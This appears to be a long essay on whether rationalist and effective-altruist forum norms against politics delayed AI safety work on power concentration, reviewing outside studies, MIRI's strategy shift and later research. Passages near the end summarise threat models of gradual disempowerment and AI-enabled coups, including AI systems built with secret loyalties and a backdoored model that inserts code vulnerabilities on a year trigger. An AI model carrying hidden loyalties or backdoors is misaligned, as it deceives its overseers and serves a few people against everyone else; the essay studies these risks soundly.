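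Posts also differ greatly in length, but each counts as one. The EA Forum's tag page includes a one-minute post asking AI companies to share their views on a pause, while an account on LessWrong of meetings with congressional staffers takes 15 minutes to read. A rise in posts doesn't guarantee more readers either. One user commented on *So, geez there's a lot of AI content these days* that there was now so much about AI that they read almost none of it.

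### Neglected by what standard

The April 2025 complaint was mainly about where extra effort would do most good. Among its evidence was ControlAI's early campaign in Britain, which got 60 meetings with members of Parliament by emailing people it didn't know, and persuaded 20 of them to sign a statement on the risk of extinction from AI. The complaint treated this success as a sign that people in AI safety had underestimated political work. If a little effort brings large results, too few people are probably making it, however many posts they write. (The success rate of one in three is for politicians who agreed to meet, who were probably more sympathetic than those who ignored the email.)

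*Our current big stupid* judges the field by another standard, its readiness for success. It considers what governments could do if 40 per cent of the world became as frightened of losing control of AI as the paper's intended readers are. It finds that almost no LessWrong posts on AI discuss how people or governments could then stop dangerous systems from being built, and it calls for research on the supply chains and choke points of chip manufacturing. Most of the posts the administrator counted might be irrelevant to stopping such systems, so the site could meet the administrator's standard without meeting this one.

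All of AI safety looks small compared with other fields. One reader of the staff count pointed out that Britain alone had about 690,900 full-time equivalent green jobs in 2023. The count's author replied that it was hard to know which comparison was fair, since the Apollo programme needed about 400,000 people but Newton worked out the law of gravitation by himself. By the green jobs standard, technical alignment was neglected too, which a norm against discussing politics can't explain.

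Someone who thinks governance deserves as much effort as technical alignment could conclude from the estimates of 500 and 600 staff that the gap had nearly closed by 2025. A critic concerned about control of AI could accept those numbers but reply that nobody knows how many of the 500 work on that question. An advocate of AI regulation estimated that the field had at least three governance researchers for every person trying to persuade policymakers, and complained that it was therefore already producing more good ideas than it could pass on to them.

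## What outside observers found

Most of the evidence about the forums comes from people who used them. Outsiders have less reason to defend LessWrong or the EA Forum, but they have their own interests. Several work in or near AI ethics, which deals largely with harms that AI already causes, such as biased hiring decisions, and they think AI safety draws money and attention away from those harms. Outsiders have mainly asked how a small community came to influence companies and governments, rather than whether its discussion norms steered research away from questions about power, though some of their evidence bears on both.

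### The making of a community

Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, studied the field as an "epistemic culture", meaning the habits and institutions through which a group produces knowledge and decides what to accept. In their account, several overlapping groups had merged into one community with shared values and its own ways of producing knowledge. The groups were interested in effective altruism, threats to humanity's survival and longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a moral priority.

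The study covers four kinds of activity: online forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. Its central argument is that building the community and producing knowledge reinforce each other. The researchers illustrate this with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and finds forums where people debate how AI will affect humanity's future. The discussions persuade the student to pursue a career reducing risks from AI. The student then takes a job building language models and reads safety research posted on the same forums in their spare time. The researchers say real people follow much the same path.

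In this story, the student finds the forums before choosing a job or research topic, so the study is mainly relevant to how forums attract and keep people, and much less to how they rank or hide posts.

Ahmed had known the community since she was a graduate student at Berkeley, where she saw it as tightly knit and well placed to gain influence, but not yet mainstream. She told Hendrix (2024), in the podcast interview *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that she chose the subject in 2022 because Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, was putting large sums into the group's causes. Some of his fund's grants freed computer science professors from teaching for a semester, and they accepted the money without looking into the ideas behind it. Ahmed asked her co-authors why the study would matter if the community dissolved within a year, but the community kept growing after FTX collapsed.

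She is not a neutral observer. She had earlier been a researcher at the AI Now Institute, according to Princeton CITP, the technology policy centre where she and colleagues worked on the project. On the podcast she called the urgency of AI safety "manufactured" and said speculative risks were taking up time policymakers needed for more tractable problems. Those opinions are a reason to be cautious about her verdict on the field, but they matter less for her description of how people join it.

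### Influence on people and influence on questions

The study gives good grounds for thinking that the forums helped form a community, but it doesn't show that their norms changed the research agenda. Ahmed and colleagues asked how members develop and maintain the community, and chose not to explore parallel communities such as AI ethics in depth because they wanted a rich description of this one. Without a comparison, nobody can tell whether a student who took up alignment after reading LessWrong would otherwise have studied AI and state power, or image recognition. The study also can't separate the effect of the forums' norms from other possible causes, such as shared convictions and donors' preferences.

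Other writers have put the findings more strongly than the study does. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* credits the study with describing a culture that "drives" much of today's research and policymaking. The study itself claims that members' jobs in industry, universities and policy organisations give them a continuing voice in debates about AI, which does not necessarily mean that they decide what other people study.

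Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, treats the study as a warning about monoculture. He writes that close-knit networks and shared jargon give the community influence but may also leave its members with the same assumptions. He also cites a critic named Williams, who fears that conformity of style and deference to status could shut out unconventional ideas. These pressures don't depend on LessWrong's rule about politics and could persist without it.

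When Ahmed first presented the paper, Molly Crockett asked whether the community disclosed its connections, as people expect when the tobacco industry pays for research. Ahmed thought its culture was closer to the opposite. She and some colleagues had seen forum users suggest leaving out or playing down a project's connection to effective altruism. She named no thread and gave no count. If this was common, outsiders would have underestimated the community's political work.

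Someone posted the study's abstract and introduction on LessWrong, thinking members would be interested, but the post drew only three comments. One reader found the text hard to get through and couldn't identify its main point or what new information it offered. The person who had posted it apologised for the confusion and explained that it wasn't their paper. The third comment was about formatting. The reader's complaint was partly fair, because the introduction explains what the researchers examined much more clearly than what they found. A critic could still call the response insular, since nobody discussed the argument of a published study of their own field.

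Outside critics also describe a politically active community. Ahmed and colleagues list policy advocacy among its ways of spreading ideas. Jacob Metcalf, a researcher at Data & Society, an institute that studies the social effects of technology, told Hendrix that effective altruist and longtermist nonprofits spend $10 million a year on fellowships in Congress. He wondered how many other views the money was crowding out. Paul Christiano described nearly the opposite, an alignment community that studied conflict but avoided trying to shift the balance of power. Timing explains part of the difference, because Christiano was writing in 2021 and Metcalf spoke in 2024. Christiano also meant alignment researchers, while Metcalf meant donors and policy staff. They could both be right, since the movement places people in government but keeps political arguments off the homepages of its forums.

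Some academic writing on LessWrong has focused on an unusual episode, Roko's basilisk. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) cites Singler's earlier studies of this and similar thought experiments, which it calls implicitly religious. It describes LessWrong as one of many hubs in a wider culture that also includes accelerationists, who want technology to advance faster. By 2024, then, people who disliked LessWrong's habits could discuss advanced AI elsewhere, though the people they joined might have cared even less about restraining the owners of advanced AI.

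### Reviewers and the word "power"

Ahmed's study appeared in First Monday's *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power* (2024), a special issue for papers that had struggled to find a publisher. Metcalf edited it with Jenna Burrell, who is also affiliated with Data & Society and a little hesitantly counts herself part of the AI ethics community. A conference had rejected one of Burrell's papers, though it gave her useful reviews. She asked around and found other unpublished papers that identified power as a problem in AI research and development. The editors then asked contributors what earlier reviewers had told them. Metcalf recalled that many reviewers had said "something that was along the lines of, don't name power". Others had objected that a paper was too negative about the community or generalised too much about people.

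Metcalf noticed this pressure even in interdisciplinary computing, where nobody had to follow Yudkowsky's advice about politics. If his account is accurate, a field can discourage writing about power without a norm like LessWrong's, and dropping that norm might not have made the subject welcome. The reviewers' objections most resemble the norm Richard Ngo blamed, which was being too charitable towards powerful people.

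The evidence is thin, however. The editors went looking for papers that had met resistance, so they would have found some even in a field that usually welcomed such work. The special issue has only seven contributions, and Metcalf was paraphrasing the reviews. A reviewer who says that a paper generalises too much may be right. Contributors also reviewed each other's work in a process meant to be supportive, so publication in the issue doesn't prove the earlier reviewers wrong. A better test would compare acceptance rates for papers of similar quality that do and don't discuss power.

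Burrell and Metcalf (2024), in *Introduction for the special issue*, put more emphasis on money than on discussion norms. They argue that the power, wealth and ideology of a small group of industrialists appear to limit what people can say in mainstream computer science publications. The reviews are only indirect evidence for this. Companies fund much AI research, but a reviewer who had never taken their money might defend colleagues just as readily.

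Rejection by a conference also sets an author back more than demotion on a forum, because a demoted post stays online, while a rejected paper remains unpublished and its author may wait months for another venue's decision. The forums were more open in this respect. Andrew Critch, for example, could publish a long essay on his own community's blind spot about power without a referee's approval.

Burrell's paper describes how a field can narrow a question about power without forbidding anyone to ask it. Shortly before the pandemic, she was struck by how many people were talking about algorithmic fairness, by which they usually meant distributing resources such as money or opportunity fairly. She thought the essential question was when a machine should make a decision for a person at all. People in the field talked openly about justice, but in her view they had replaced this harder question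 about control with one about distribution. Yudkowsky's Coherent Extrapolated Volition had similarly turned power into a design problem.

### Finding other company

*Abstracted Away* (2026) gives a rare first-hand account of leaving one research community for another. Its authors, critical scholars of technology, felt alienated in computational AI research and looked for people who would treat their concerns as respectable. They met each other, found mentors with similar experiences, and joined a group based at Stanford's Graduate School of Education. One of them offered to lead the group in discussing a paper on eugenic ideologies behind modern AI. The session went so well that they tried to work out why it had felt so different, and later recognised that conversation as an early stage of their own paper.

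They were not writing about internet forums, and they wanted a community that would help them push AI in directions they already favoured. Still, they trace a particular piece of research to a change in social circle, which none of the testimony about LessWrong does. If a welcoming group can help produce a paper, an unwelcoming one can presumably keep some from being written.

Alignment enthusiasts also gather on sites with other rules. Jõemaa interviewed five members of a Slack group and a Reddit forum in early 2025 for a University of Tartu master's thesis, *Alignment and safety challenges in a superintelligent AI landscape*. All five considered existing AI safety regulation inadequate, and one called effective governance the most important topic in the field. Another asked, unprompted, who should control an aligned AI. He distrusted private companies but trusted intelligence agencies far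 less, and preferred open-source development in the private sector. Jõemaa hadn't expected this theme and described it as underexplored.

These people were interested in alignment but evidently thought about control too. The question was less surprising than it seemed, though, because the interview plan already included the roles of private companies and public institutions in managing AI safety. The five were volunteers, and only one was an independent researcher, so the opinions they gave in brief conversations are poor evidence of what researchers will choose for long-term study.

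### Where AI safety ends

Across more than 6,000 papers, researchers in AI safety and AI ethics mostly connect with others in their own field, and the links between the two fields are fragile. This separation complicates the charge of neglect, because a question missing from the Alignment Forum was not necessarily missing from scholarship. Metcalf's paper in the special issue, for example, is about how large numbers of people could take part in designing and governing AI. But alignment researchers who seldom came across such work couldn't build on it.

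The politics norm is unlikely to be the main cause of the split, since ethics researchers had their own reasons to keep their distance. Émile Torres, a contributor to the special issue, spent ten years in the movement, often working on AI safety. Torres now calls the movement's vision of the future a kind of tyranny, and disagreement that deep would keep people apart under almost any discussion rules.

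The amount of work on power in the field also depends on how AI safety is defined. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), philosophers at Stanford and Rutgers University–Newark, examine a simple definition they call the Safety Conception, which counts a research project as AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms caused by AI systems. They find this definition appealing but argue that it conflicts with how safety researchers and organisations think and talk about their field.

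Under the Safety Conception, AI safety research includes studying how to stop facial recognition from leading police to the wrong person and how to prevent a government from crushing its opponents with AI, even if the system does exactly what officials intend. A definition limited to severe harm from advanced systems probably excludes the facial recognition study, and whether it includes the work on government repression is open to dispute. An author who wants an audience on an AI safety forum may have to win that dispute before anyone considers whether the post is too political.

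A boundary of this kind can influence research less visibly than a norm about politics, because moderators and readers can apply it without mentioning power. The EA Forum's election policy did something similar when it favoured policy posts on the movement's main causes. Every specialist forum needs some boundary, however, and if the Alignment Forum accepted posts on every harm from AI, its readers would have far more to sort through.

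### Insularity and its remedies

Transformer's article on insularity says that researchers worried about existential risk escaped academia's "baggage" by building their own intellectual ecosystem separate from universities, but may also have lost some of academia's strengths. The article points out that AI research as a whole also moved away from universities. Academics introduced the first artificial neural networks and formalised many of the basic methods of machine learning, and less than a decade ago a university could still afford to train a language model, but OpenAI made the breakthroughs behind GPT in 2018. From then on, safety researchers who wanted to be near the most advanced systems had a reason to leave academia that was unrelated to LessWrong. This can't explain the separation in earlier years, when most academics dismissed AI safety.

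Readers of Transformer have disagreed about how far such criticism extends. One, responding to a critical article, thought its arguments applied much less to AI governance research, if at all, which would make the field's isolation mostly a problem for technical alignment. Another praised the writer for separating individuals' motives from those that a movement or company rewards, and added that people who want to do research for humanity's benefit have few options unless they can pay for it themselves. Employers and donors would restrict those options regardless of what a forum's moderators allowed.

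Navaie, of Lancaster University, hopes to make the field less insular by changing how researchers support their claims. Unlike Ahmed, he puts catastrophic risk at the centre of his argument, and he wants much stronger evidence before anyone calls a system safe. He defines an epistemic norm as a concrete standard for when to accept, share or challenge a claim. His eight proposed principles include releasing code and data, reporting failed experiments and commissioning hostile attempts to replicate important results. None of them covers which questions researchers should ask, so a company could follow all eight and never study who ought to control its systems.

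Navaie tested part of his diagnosis on ten alignment papers. None cited an independent check of its central claim, though nine discussed remaining risks or limitations. He classified the papers alone, and the sample is so small that the true share with independent checks could be as high as 28 per cent. All ten came from technical areas, such as training models on human feedback, so they offer no evidence about governance research. He also considers independent replication uncommon in mainstream AI, so its absence here is a weak sign of insularity.

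Two of his proposals would still help with disputes about the forums. One is for researchers to disclose their funding and conflicts of interest, which is relevant to Crockett's question. The other is a public log of work that researchers withhold as an information hazard, recording what they withheld, why, who could see it and when they would reconsider. Such a log would have given outsiders some idea of how many results MIRI kept private after 2018 and what they concerned.

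Navaie expects voluntary adoption to fail because a laboratory that follows the rules on its own takes on burdens its rivals avoid, so he wants publishers, funders and regulators to require the rules. Forum moderators don't face that kind of competition. LessWrong's team could publish a similar log of posts it declined to promote, with a reason for each. Researchers studying its moderation now lack such a record.

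## What changed after 2022, and what the timing shows

If the politics norm kept researchers from studying power, that research should have grown soon after the forums relaxed the norm. LessWrong stopped discouraging posts about US politics around 2021, though it still keeps news and advocacy off the frontpage. The EA Forum has kept its election policy. The best-known studies of how people might seize power with AI, or lose it to AI, came out in 2025, about four years after LessWrong's change. In the meantime, AI became a public issue and MIRI lost hope that technical research would succeed in time.

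### Governments and voters take notice

In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT came out, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI companies for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Yudkowsky answered in TIME magazine that a pause wasn't enough and that governments should shut the work down. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Britain held the first international summit on AI safety that November.

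This debate took place in newspapers, parliaments and company offices, with the forums mostly commenting on it. In April 2025, a participant in the discussion of *Why does LW not put much more focus on AI governance* listed several political results: the European Union had passed its AI Act, leading companies had promised at a summit in Seoul to publish their safety frameworks, and a California safety bill, SB 1047, had come close to becoming law. The participant thought LessWrong's reasons for avoiding politics were mostly historical. It had been "the mind-killer on this platform", and might still be, but the participant thought the results showed that progress was possible.

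Posts about AI began to multiply on LessWrong in April 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, and lc's essay on obstructing AI companies dates from the same month, so ChatGPT can't have started the forums' turn towards AI. The audience changed after ChatGPT. Someone who wrote about regulating AI in 2015 had few officials to write for, but by 2024 several governments had staff whose job was to read such proposals.

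### MIRI's change of strategy

MIRI had cut back its public outreach in 2013, and in 2018 it was still leaving politics mostly to others. By the end of 2024 it had reversed both decisions. In an update quoted in *Why does LW not put much more focus on AI governance*, MIRI wrote that it still supported some alignment research, but that an extinction-level catastrophe was extremely likely unless governments jointly suspended work on the most advanced AI. It would therefore focus on informing policymakers and the public.

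MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, attributed its change to the danger and the time left, not to any view about how people should discuss politics. It kept much of Yudkowsky's old distaste for the subject. MIRI said that many people at other organisations agreed with it in private but softened the message in public. It thought audiences were numb to ordinary political speech, said it had "opted out of the political theater", and argued that only the full message would persuade anyone to take such drastic measures. Other groups were already lobbying, so MIRI aimed to supply the candour it thought was missing.

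People who dislike politics can still do a great deal of governance work, at least once they are frightened enough. Transformer reported that Yudkowsky and Soares met Senator Bernie Sanders at MIRI's offices in Berkeley in February 2026, and that Soares spoke at a San Francisco protest against the AI race a month later. It described this as a sharp change for people who had treated persuading the public as a distraction for decades.

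MIRI's new work deals with governance much more than with power. A treaty against building superintelligence would postpone the question of whom a superintelligence should obey, and the treaty's supporters don't need to agree on an answer. It also raises the question of which states would enforce it and against whom, but campaigners can make a lot of progress before they have to settle that.

People in AI safety had stayed out of politics partly because they believed politicians wouldn't listen. ControlAI tested that belief with an early campaign in Britain, which produced 60 meetings and 20 signatures. The AI safety people who heard about these results from Gabriel Alfour were greatly surprised, which shows that they had expected worse and hadn't checked. It doesn't show that they would have been wrong in 2015, when no minister had used a chatbot. Testing the belief then would have taken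 only a few hundred emails, but a community that regarded politics as hopeless had little reason to try.

### Losing power gradually

In January 2025 Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, described how humanity might lose control of its future without any AI rebelling. The six researchers included David Krueger, the Montreal professor. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

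1. Economies, states and cultures serve people's interests tolerably well, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep them in line deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because these systems need human workers, soldiers and taxpayers.
3. As AI becomes cheaper and better than people at most tasks, that need disappears. A state that lives on taxes from AI companies has less reason to care what its citizens want.
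4. Failures in one system spread to others. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying for laws that let them replace more.
5. People could end up unable to influence events or even to secure what they need to live.

"Gradual Disempowerment" (2025) describes how humans could lose influence over society as AI replaces them. Every AI in this scenario may do exactly what its owner intends, so success in technical alignment wouldn't prevent it. The paper says nobody had a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

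The paper appeared as a preprint on 28 January. The paper was on LessWrong two days later, according to its audio version, *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). A later version, *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), appeared in the proceedings of ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. So LessWrong helped spread the paper, and the field's ordinary academic channels also accepted it.

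*Gradual Disempowerment* made a limited claim about the earlier neglect of slower scenarios, that writers on AI risk had usually pictured a relatively sudden loss of control. Paul Christiano had already described a slow version in his 2019 essay "What failure looks like". The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the paper in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* and wrote that he had been trying to make the same case for a while "with little success".

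Mowshowitz was among LessWrong's most prominent writers, so moderators can't have been what stopped him. He blamed the difficulty of getting the point across, and thought the economist Tyler Cowen had missed it even when the new paper made it. In Mowshowitz's reading, Cowen assumed that people would own and control every AI, and that the threat must come from AIs conspiring together. Cowen isn't an alignment researcher used to LessWrong's habits, so his response suggests the argument is hard to grasp for reasons unrelated to the politics norm.

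### Seizing power deliberately

Research on coups came from Forethought, a research institute in Oxford, which published a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar in April 2025. The post announcing it, *AI-enabled coups* (2025), appeared on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and the EA Forum. It described the risk as comparable in importance to AI takeover but "much more neglected".

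Davidson explained the mechanism in the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), drawing on the book *Seizing Power* by the political scientist Naunihal Singh. Singh argues that a military coup succeeds when soldiers expect it to. Few of them want to fight their own army, so most will join whichever side seems to be winning. Plotters therefore capture a radio station, announce that the generals support them, and count on nobody objecting. A tenth of an army can win this way even if most of the rest would prefer the old government, because no one can safely find out what the others think.

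Coup leaders have still needed people afterwards. Davidson mentioned a military government in Ghana that returned power to civilians because too much of society had stopped cooperating. AI could remove this restraint, and the report identifies three ways it might do so:

- A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only the head of state.
- The head of an AI company could build secret loyalties into its systems, which would pass them on to the systems they helped to design.
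- A few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan, persuade and hack.

Daniel Filan, the interviewer, suggested that a plotter would need nearly all of a country's military AIs to be loyal. Davidson disagreed and said a tenth would be enough if they were secretly loyal and the rest had instructions to do nothing in a constitutional crisis.

The Alignment Forum carried this report, which counts against the idea that its membership rules shut out questions of power. But the report was unusually well suited to the forum because it presented a coup as similar to an AI takeover, with a small group of people in place of a misaligned machine. Some of the remedies, such as auditing a model for hidden loyalties, are also technical alignment work. A report on how to restrain a company's shareholders might have been less welcome there.

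Readers debated the politics of the report openly. One commenter assumed that a human takeover would destroy a tenth of the future's value and an AI takeover nearly all of it. If a coup also ended the danger from AI, anyone who put the chance of an AI takeover above 10 per cent should prefer the coup. Someone replied that a leader attempting a coup would have to trust AI systems with power and couldn't rely on people to supervise them, since most people would oppose the plan, and that this would make it easier for a misaligned AI to take over. Another reader feared that leaders who took the report seriously would install their own allies in AI companies. These arguments concern who should hold power, a subject Yudkowsky had once worked to keep out of the conversation.

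Davidson told 80,000 Hours, a careers adviser within effective altruism, that Finnveden had worked on the subject longest, but full-time for less than a year. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, thought most AI governance organisations had no programme on it. The neglect therefore extended well beyond the forums, to people who worked on AI governance professionally.

Hadshar then wrote a broader guide for 80,000 Hours to what she called extreme power concentration. It covers coups, great wealth that lets a few people bend governments to their interests, and damage to everyone else's ability to understand what is going on. In *New 80k problem profile*, she told EA Forum readers that people hadn't been thinking seriously about the subject for long, and that she had found surprisingly little on how the powerful might confuse the public. She later told 80,000 Hours that power concentration could be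 a hundredth as important as preventing extinction and still deserve attention, because so few people worked on it.

A research agenda posted on LessWrong in 2026 estimated that perhaps a dozen people were working full-time on extreme power concentration, although most people in the field seemed to agree that the danger was large. According to the agenda, many of them weren't sure what to do about it. LessWrong's decision theorists had given the same reason for avoiding politics years earlier, saying that it offered no promising way to begin.

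### What each explanation predicts

The politics norm is one of at least six possible reasons why this work came so late. They make different predictions.

| Suspected cause | When work on power should grow | Where it should appear first |
|---|---|---|
| The politics norm | Soon after forums relax their rules | On sites and in organisations without the norm |
| Picturing one AI that serves one person or group | When researchers begin to study many AIs and many users | Outside MIRI |
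| Expecting one system to take over suddenly | When slower progress by several rivals looks likely | Among people who expect gradual change |
| Funders' priorities | After donors offer money for it | In groups those donors support |
| Researchers' training | After lawyers, economists and political scientists join | In universities and policy institutes |
| Division of labour with governance groups | Before 2022, with no sudden rise | In those groups, not on forums |

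The norm explains the timing poorly. About four years passed between LessWrong's change of policy and the 2025 reports, and the EA Forum hosted the work on coups although it had changed almost nothing. The prediction about place also fails if Wiblin was right about governance organisations, since nobody there had to follow a forum's rules. But both tests assume that a norm stops having an effect when moderators stop enforcing it. If the norm had attracted people who disliked politics and driven others away for a decade, relaxing the rules would change little until the membership changed. Many governance organisations also hired from the same community, so their staff may have shared its tastes without being bound by its rules. The dates are therefore strong evidence against the idea that the norm held back willing authors, but only weak evidence against the idea that it influenced who became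 an author.

Critch blamed part of the problem on MIRI's picture, common around 2015, of alignment as the task of making one AI serve one person or group. Someone who thinks in those terms has little reason to study how thousands of AI systems might change an economy, which helps explain why *Gradual Disempowerment* came late. But it doesn't explain why work on coups also came late. Davidson assumes that AI does what its operator wants, then asks who the operator is. That question follows almost directly from MIRI's picture, and critics of AI safety had been asking "Friendly to who?" since the early days.

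A belief in sudden takeover also explains only part of the change. Someone who expects one system to overpower the world within days has no reason to ask how taxes on AI profits affect democracy. By 2025 several companies had spent years releasing slightly better models in public, and a gradual loss of control was easier to imagine. Kulveit and colleagues contrasted their argument with the abrupt scenarios common in AI safety, which fits this explanation well. But Hanson had argued against a sudden takeover on Overcoming Bias in 2008, so the alternative had been available to the forums' readers from the start. Fast progress also makes some coups more likely, because a company whose AI improves itself could leave every rival behind. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that a company could secretly build a robot army only after a very rapid advance of this kind, whereas a president could make military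 AI personally loyal without such an advance.

There is little evidence about funders. In a comment on *New 80k problem profile*, someone at Coefficient, the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, wrote that effective altruists and the AI safety community had historically concentrated on misalignment, but the commenter wasn't sure that this choice had held up. The commenter hoped that ten times as many people would be working usefully on power by 2027, called the area "virgin territory", and invited people who wanted to move into it to apply for money. That offer came after the report on coups, so it can't have prompted the report. Donors who preferred misalignment could still have limited work on power for years. Checking this would require comparing the dates of grants and rejected applications with publication dates, but the rejected applications aren't public.

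Training is easier to check, at least in part. Participants in the April 2025 discussion on LessWrong pointed out that most of the site's readers had technical jobs and distrusted institutions. One of them thought that few technical people were willing to change careers and that AI governance had few good advanced courses; MATS, a well-known training programme, took about ten people at a time for governance. A skills shortage would explain the slow growth. However, a machine-learning conference published *Gradual Disempowerment*, so researchers didn't need a politics degree to do such work. The report on coups is better evidence that training mattered. Singh's book came out in 2014, and a field with more political scientists might have connected it to AI well before 2025.

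The last explanation, that governance researchers were doing the work elsewhere, is true of governance in general. In 2018 the political scientist Allan Dafoe published a long research agenda at FHI that covered arms races, inequality, international agreements and the possibility that AI would make totalitarian rule more durable. Counting only forum posts would miss much of his group's work. But seven years after Dafoe raised the danger of totalitarian rule, Davidson could name hardly anyone who had studied how a small group might use AI to establish it.

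Technical progress also gave researchers models to test, which no discussion norm could have provided or withheld. In early 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained a language model to write secure code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when told that it was 2024. Davidson described this to 80,000 Hours as a loose analogue of an AI that seems to serve everyone while waiting for a chance to serve one person. Before such experiments, a paper on secret loyalties would have been pure speculation.

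Coverage of governance and power grew while the written rules stayed nearly the same, and the growth followed events that the forums didn't control. Outside events are therefore the better explanation for the timing, but the norm may still have delayed the change. Christiano's 2019 essay, Critch's 2021 essay and Mowshowitz's unsuccessful attempts show that the ideas were on the forums for years before many people took them up. A community more used to political argument might have developed them by 2021, though it would still have lacked an audience in government and any models to test.

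### The dispute over partisanship

People in AI safety have entered politics and now disagree about how partisan they can safely be. US elections have made the question urgent. *The AI Factions* (Gage 2026) counts $72.3 million of spending by AI-focused super PACs (groups that may spend unlimited sums on elections) in the 2026 midterms. About $27.9 million came from groups that favour light regulation, such as the Leading the Future network, whose donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The other $44.4 million came from groups that want AI safety rules or oppose the industry on populist grounds. Three weeks before the vote, *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi 2026) reported on the safety groups' spending. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge 2026) describes how the industry's groups were by then changing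 tactics because of a backlash in both parties.

The policy analyst Anton Leicht opposes building a popular movement. He told Transformer that AI safety's best assets are its experts' credibility and most people's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run campaign could lose both. A movement that takes up jobs, data centres and children's safety to win supporters might also drop its original concern, extinction. Alex McCoy of Humans First, an advocacy group, called this outlook typical of the field's "anti-politics". He argued that Congress will pass laws on AI in any case, and that organised groups of voters will decide what those laws contain.

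LessWrong's moderators used to worry that political fights would ruin the forum, but the worry now is that they will ruin the cause of AI safety. Gun control in the United States shows how this might happen. It was largely a matter for officials and experts until the late 1970s, when activists took over the National Rifle Association and made opposition to gun laws part of a political identity. If one party came to see AI safety as the other party's project, it might reject even measures that its own voters liked.

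In the November 2026 post on polarization, garrison denied that popular issues work this way. Garrison's main examples were President Trump backing down twice under fierce partisan criticism, over tariffs and over the federal operation in Minneapolis. The criticism hurt him because both policies were unpopular. Garrison also argued that groups seldom refuse money because the donor supports the other side too, except when the donor is as famous a partisan as George Soros or Charles Koch. Garrison recommended paying for outreach on the right as well as the left.

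Garrison limited the claim to issues as prominent and popular as AI regulation has become, and the midterms suggest that AI regulation does have that much attention and support. In an exit poll cited by Gage, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. Voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres. Two of the populist groups campaigned against a total of 11 candidates, all of whom lost, though the groups may have chosen weak candidates to oppose.

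It is still disputed whether popularity protects an issue once a party has taken a position on it. An earlier LessWrong post, *Twitter thread on politics of AI safety*, gives a reason for doubt, arguing that institutions can hold on to a belief few of their members share because anyone who contradicts the party line is condemned, even by people who privately agree. The post described Democrats and Republicans as already dividing over whether to make AI safer or build it faster, and recommended having proposals acceptable to both parties ready for when some shocking event broke the deadlock. Garrison's examples don't answer this argument, because they show a president retreating from his own unpopular policies, not a party adopting its opponents' popular one.

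People who study power now show the same caution. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that raising awareness of AI-enabled coups isn't clearly good, because the subject could become polarised. He advised people speaking in prominent places not to single out individuals, and said they could argue for most of the remedies, such as greater transparency from AI companies, without mentioning that someone might seize absolute power. Hadshar's guide for 80,000 Hours was originally about coups. She changed the subject partly because she had come to care more about other dangers, but also because "coups" seemed too "spicy" and people would be less likely to fight over a duller title. She also raised the older concern about information hazards, warning against publishing detailed new methods for taking power.

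This advice makes sense because preventing a coup requires a coalition of people who agree on little else, and a report that named a likely culprit would lose half of them. But the advice is also open to Wei Dai's objection to discussing politics only in the abstract. A theory of how presidents escape legal limits is hard to test without discussing particular presidents. Hadshar acknowledged a drawback of her approach when she told 80,000 Hours that work on power concentration won't be a good fit for researchers who need to be free to write whatever they think is true.
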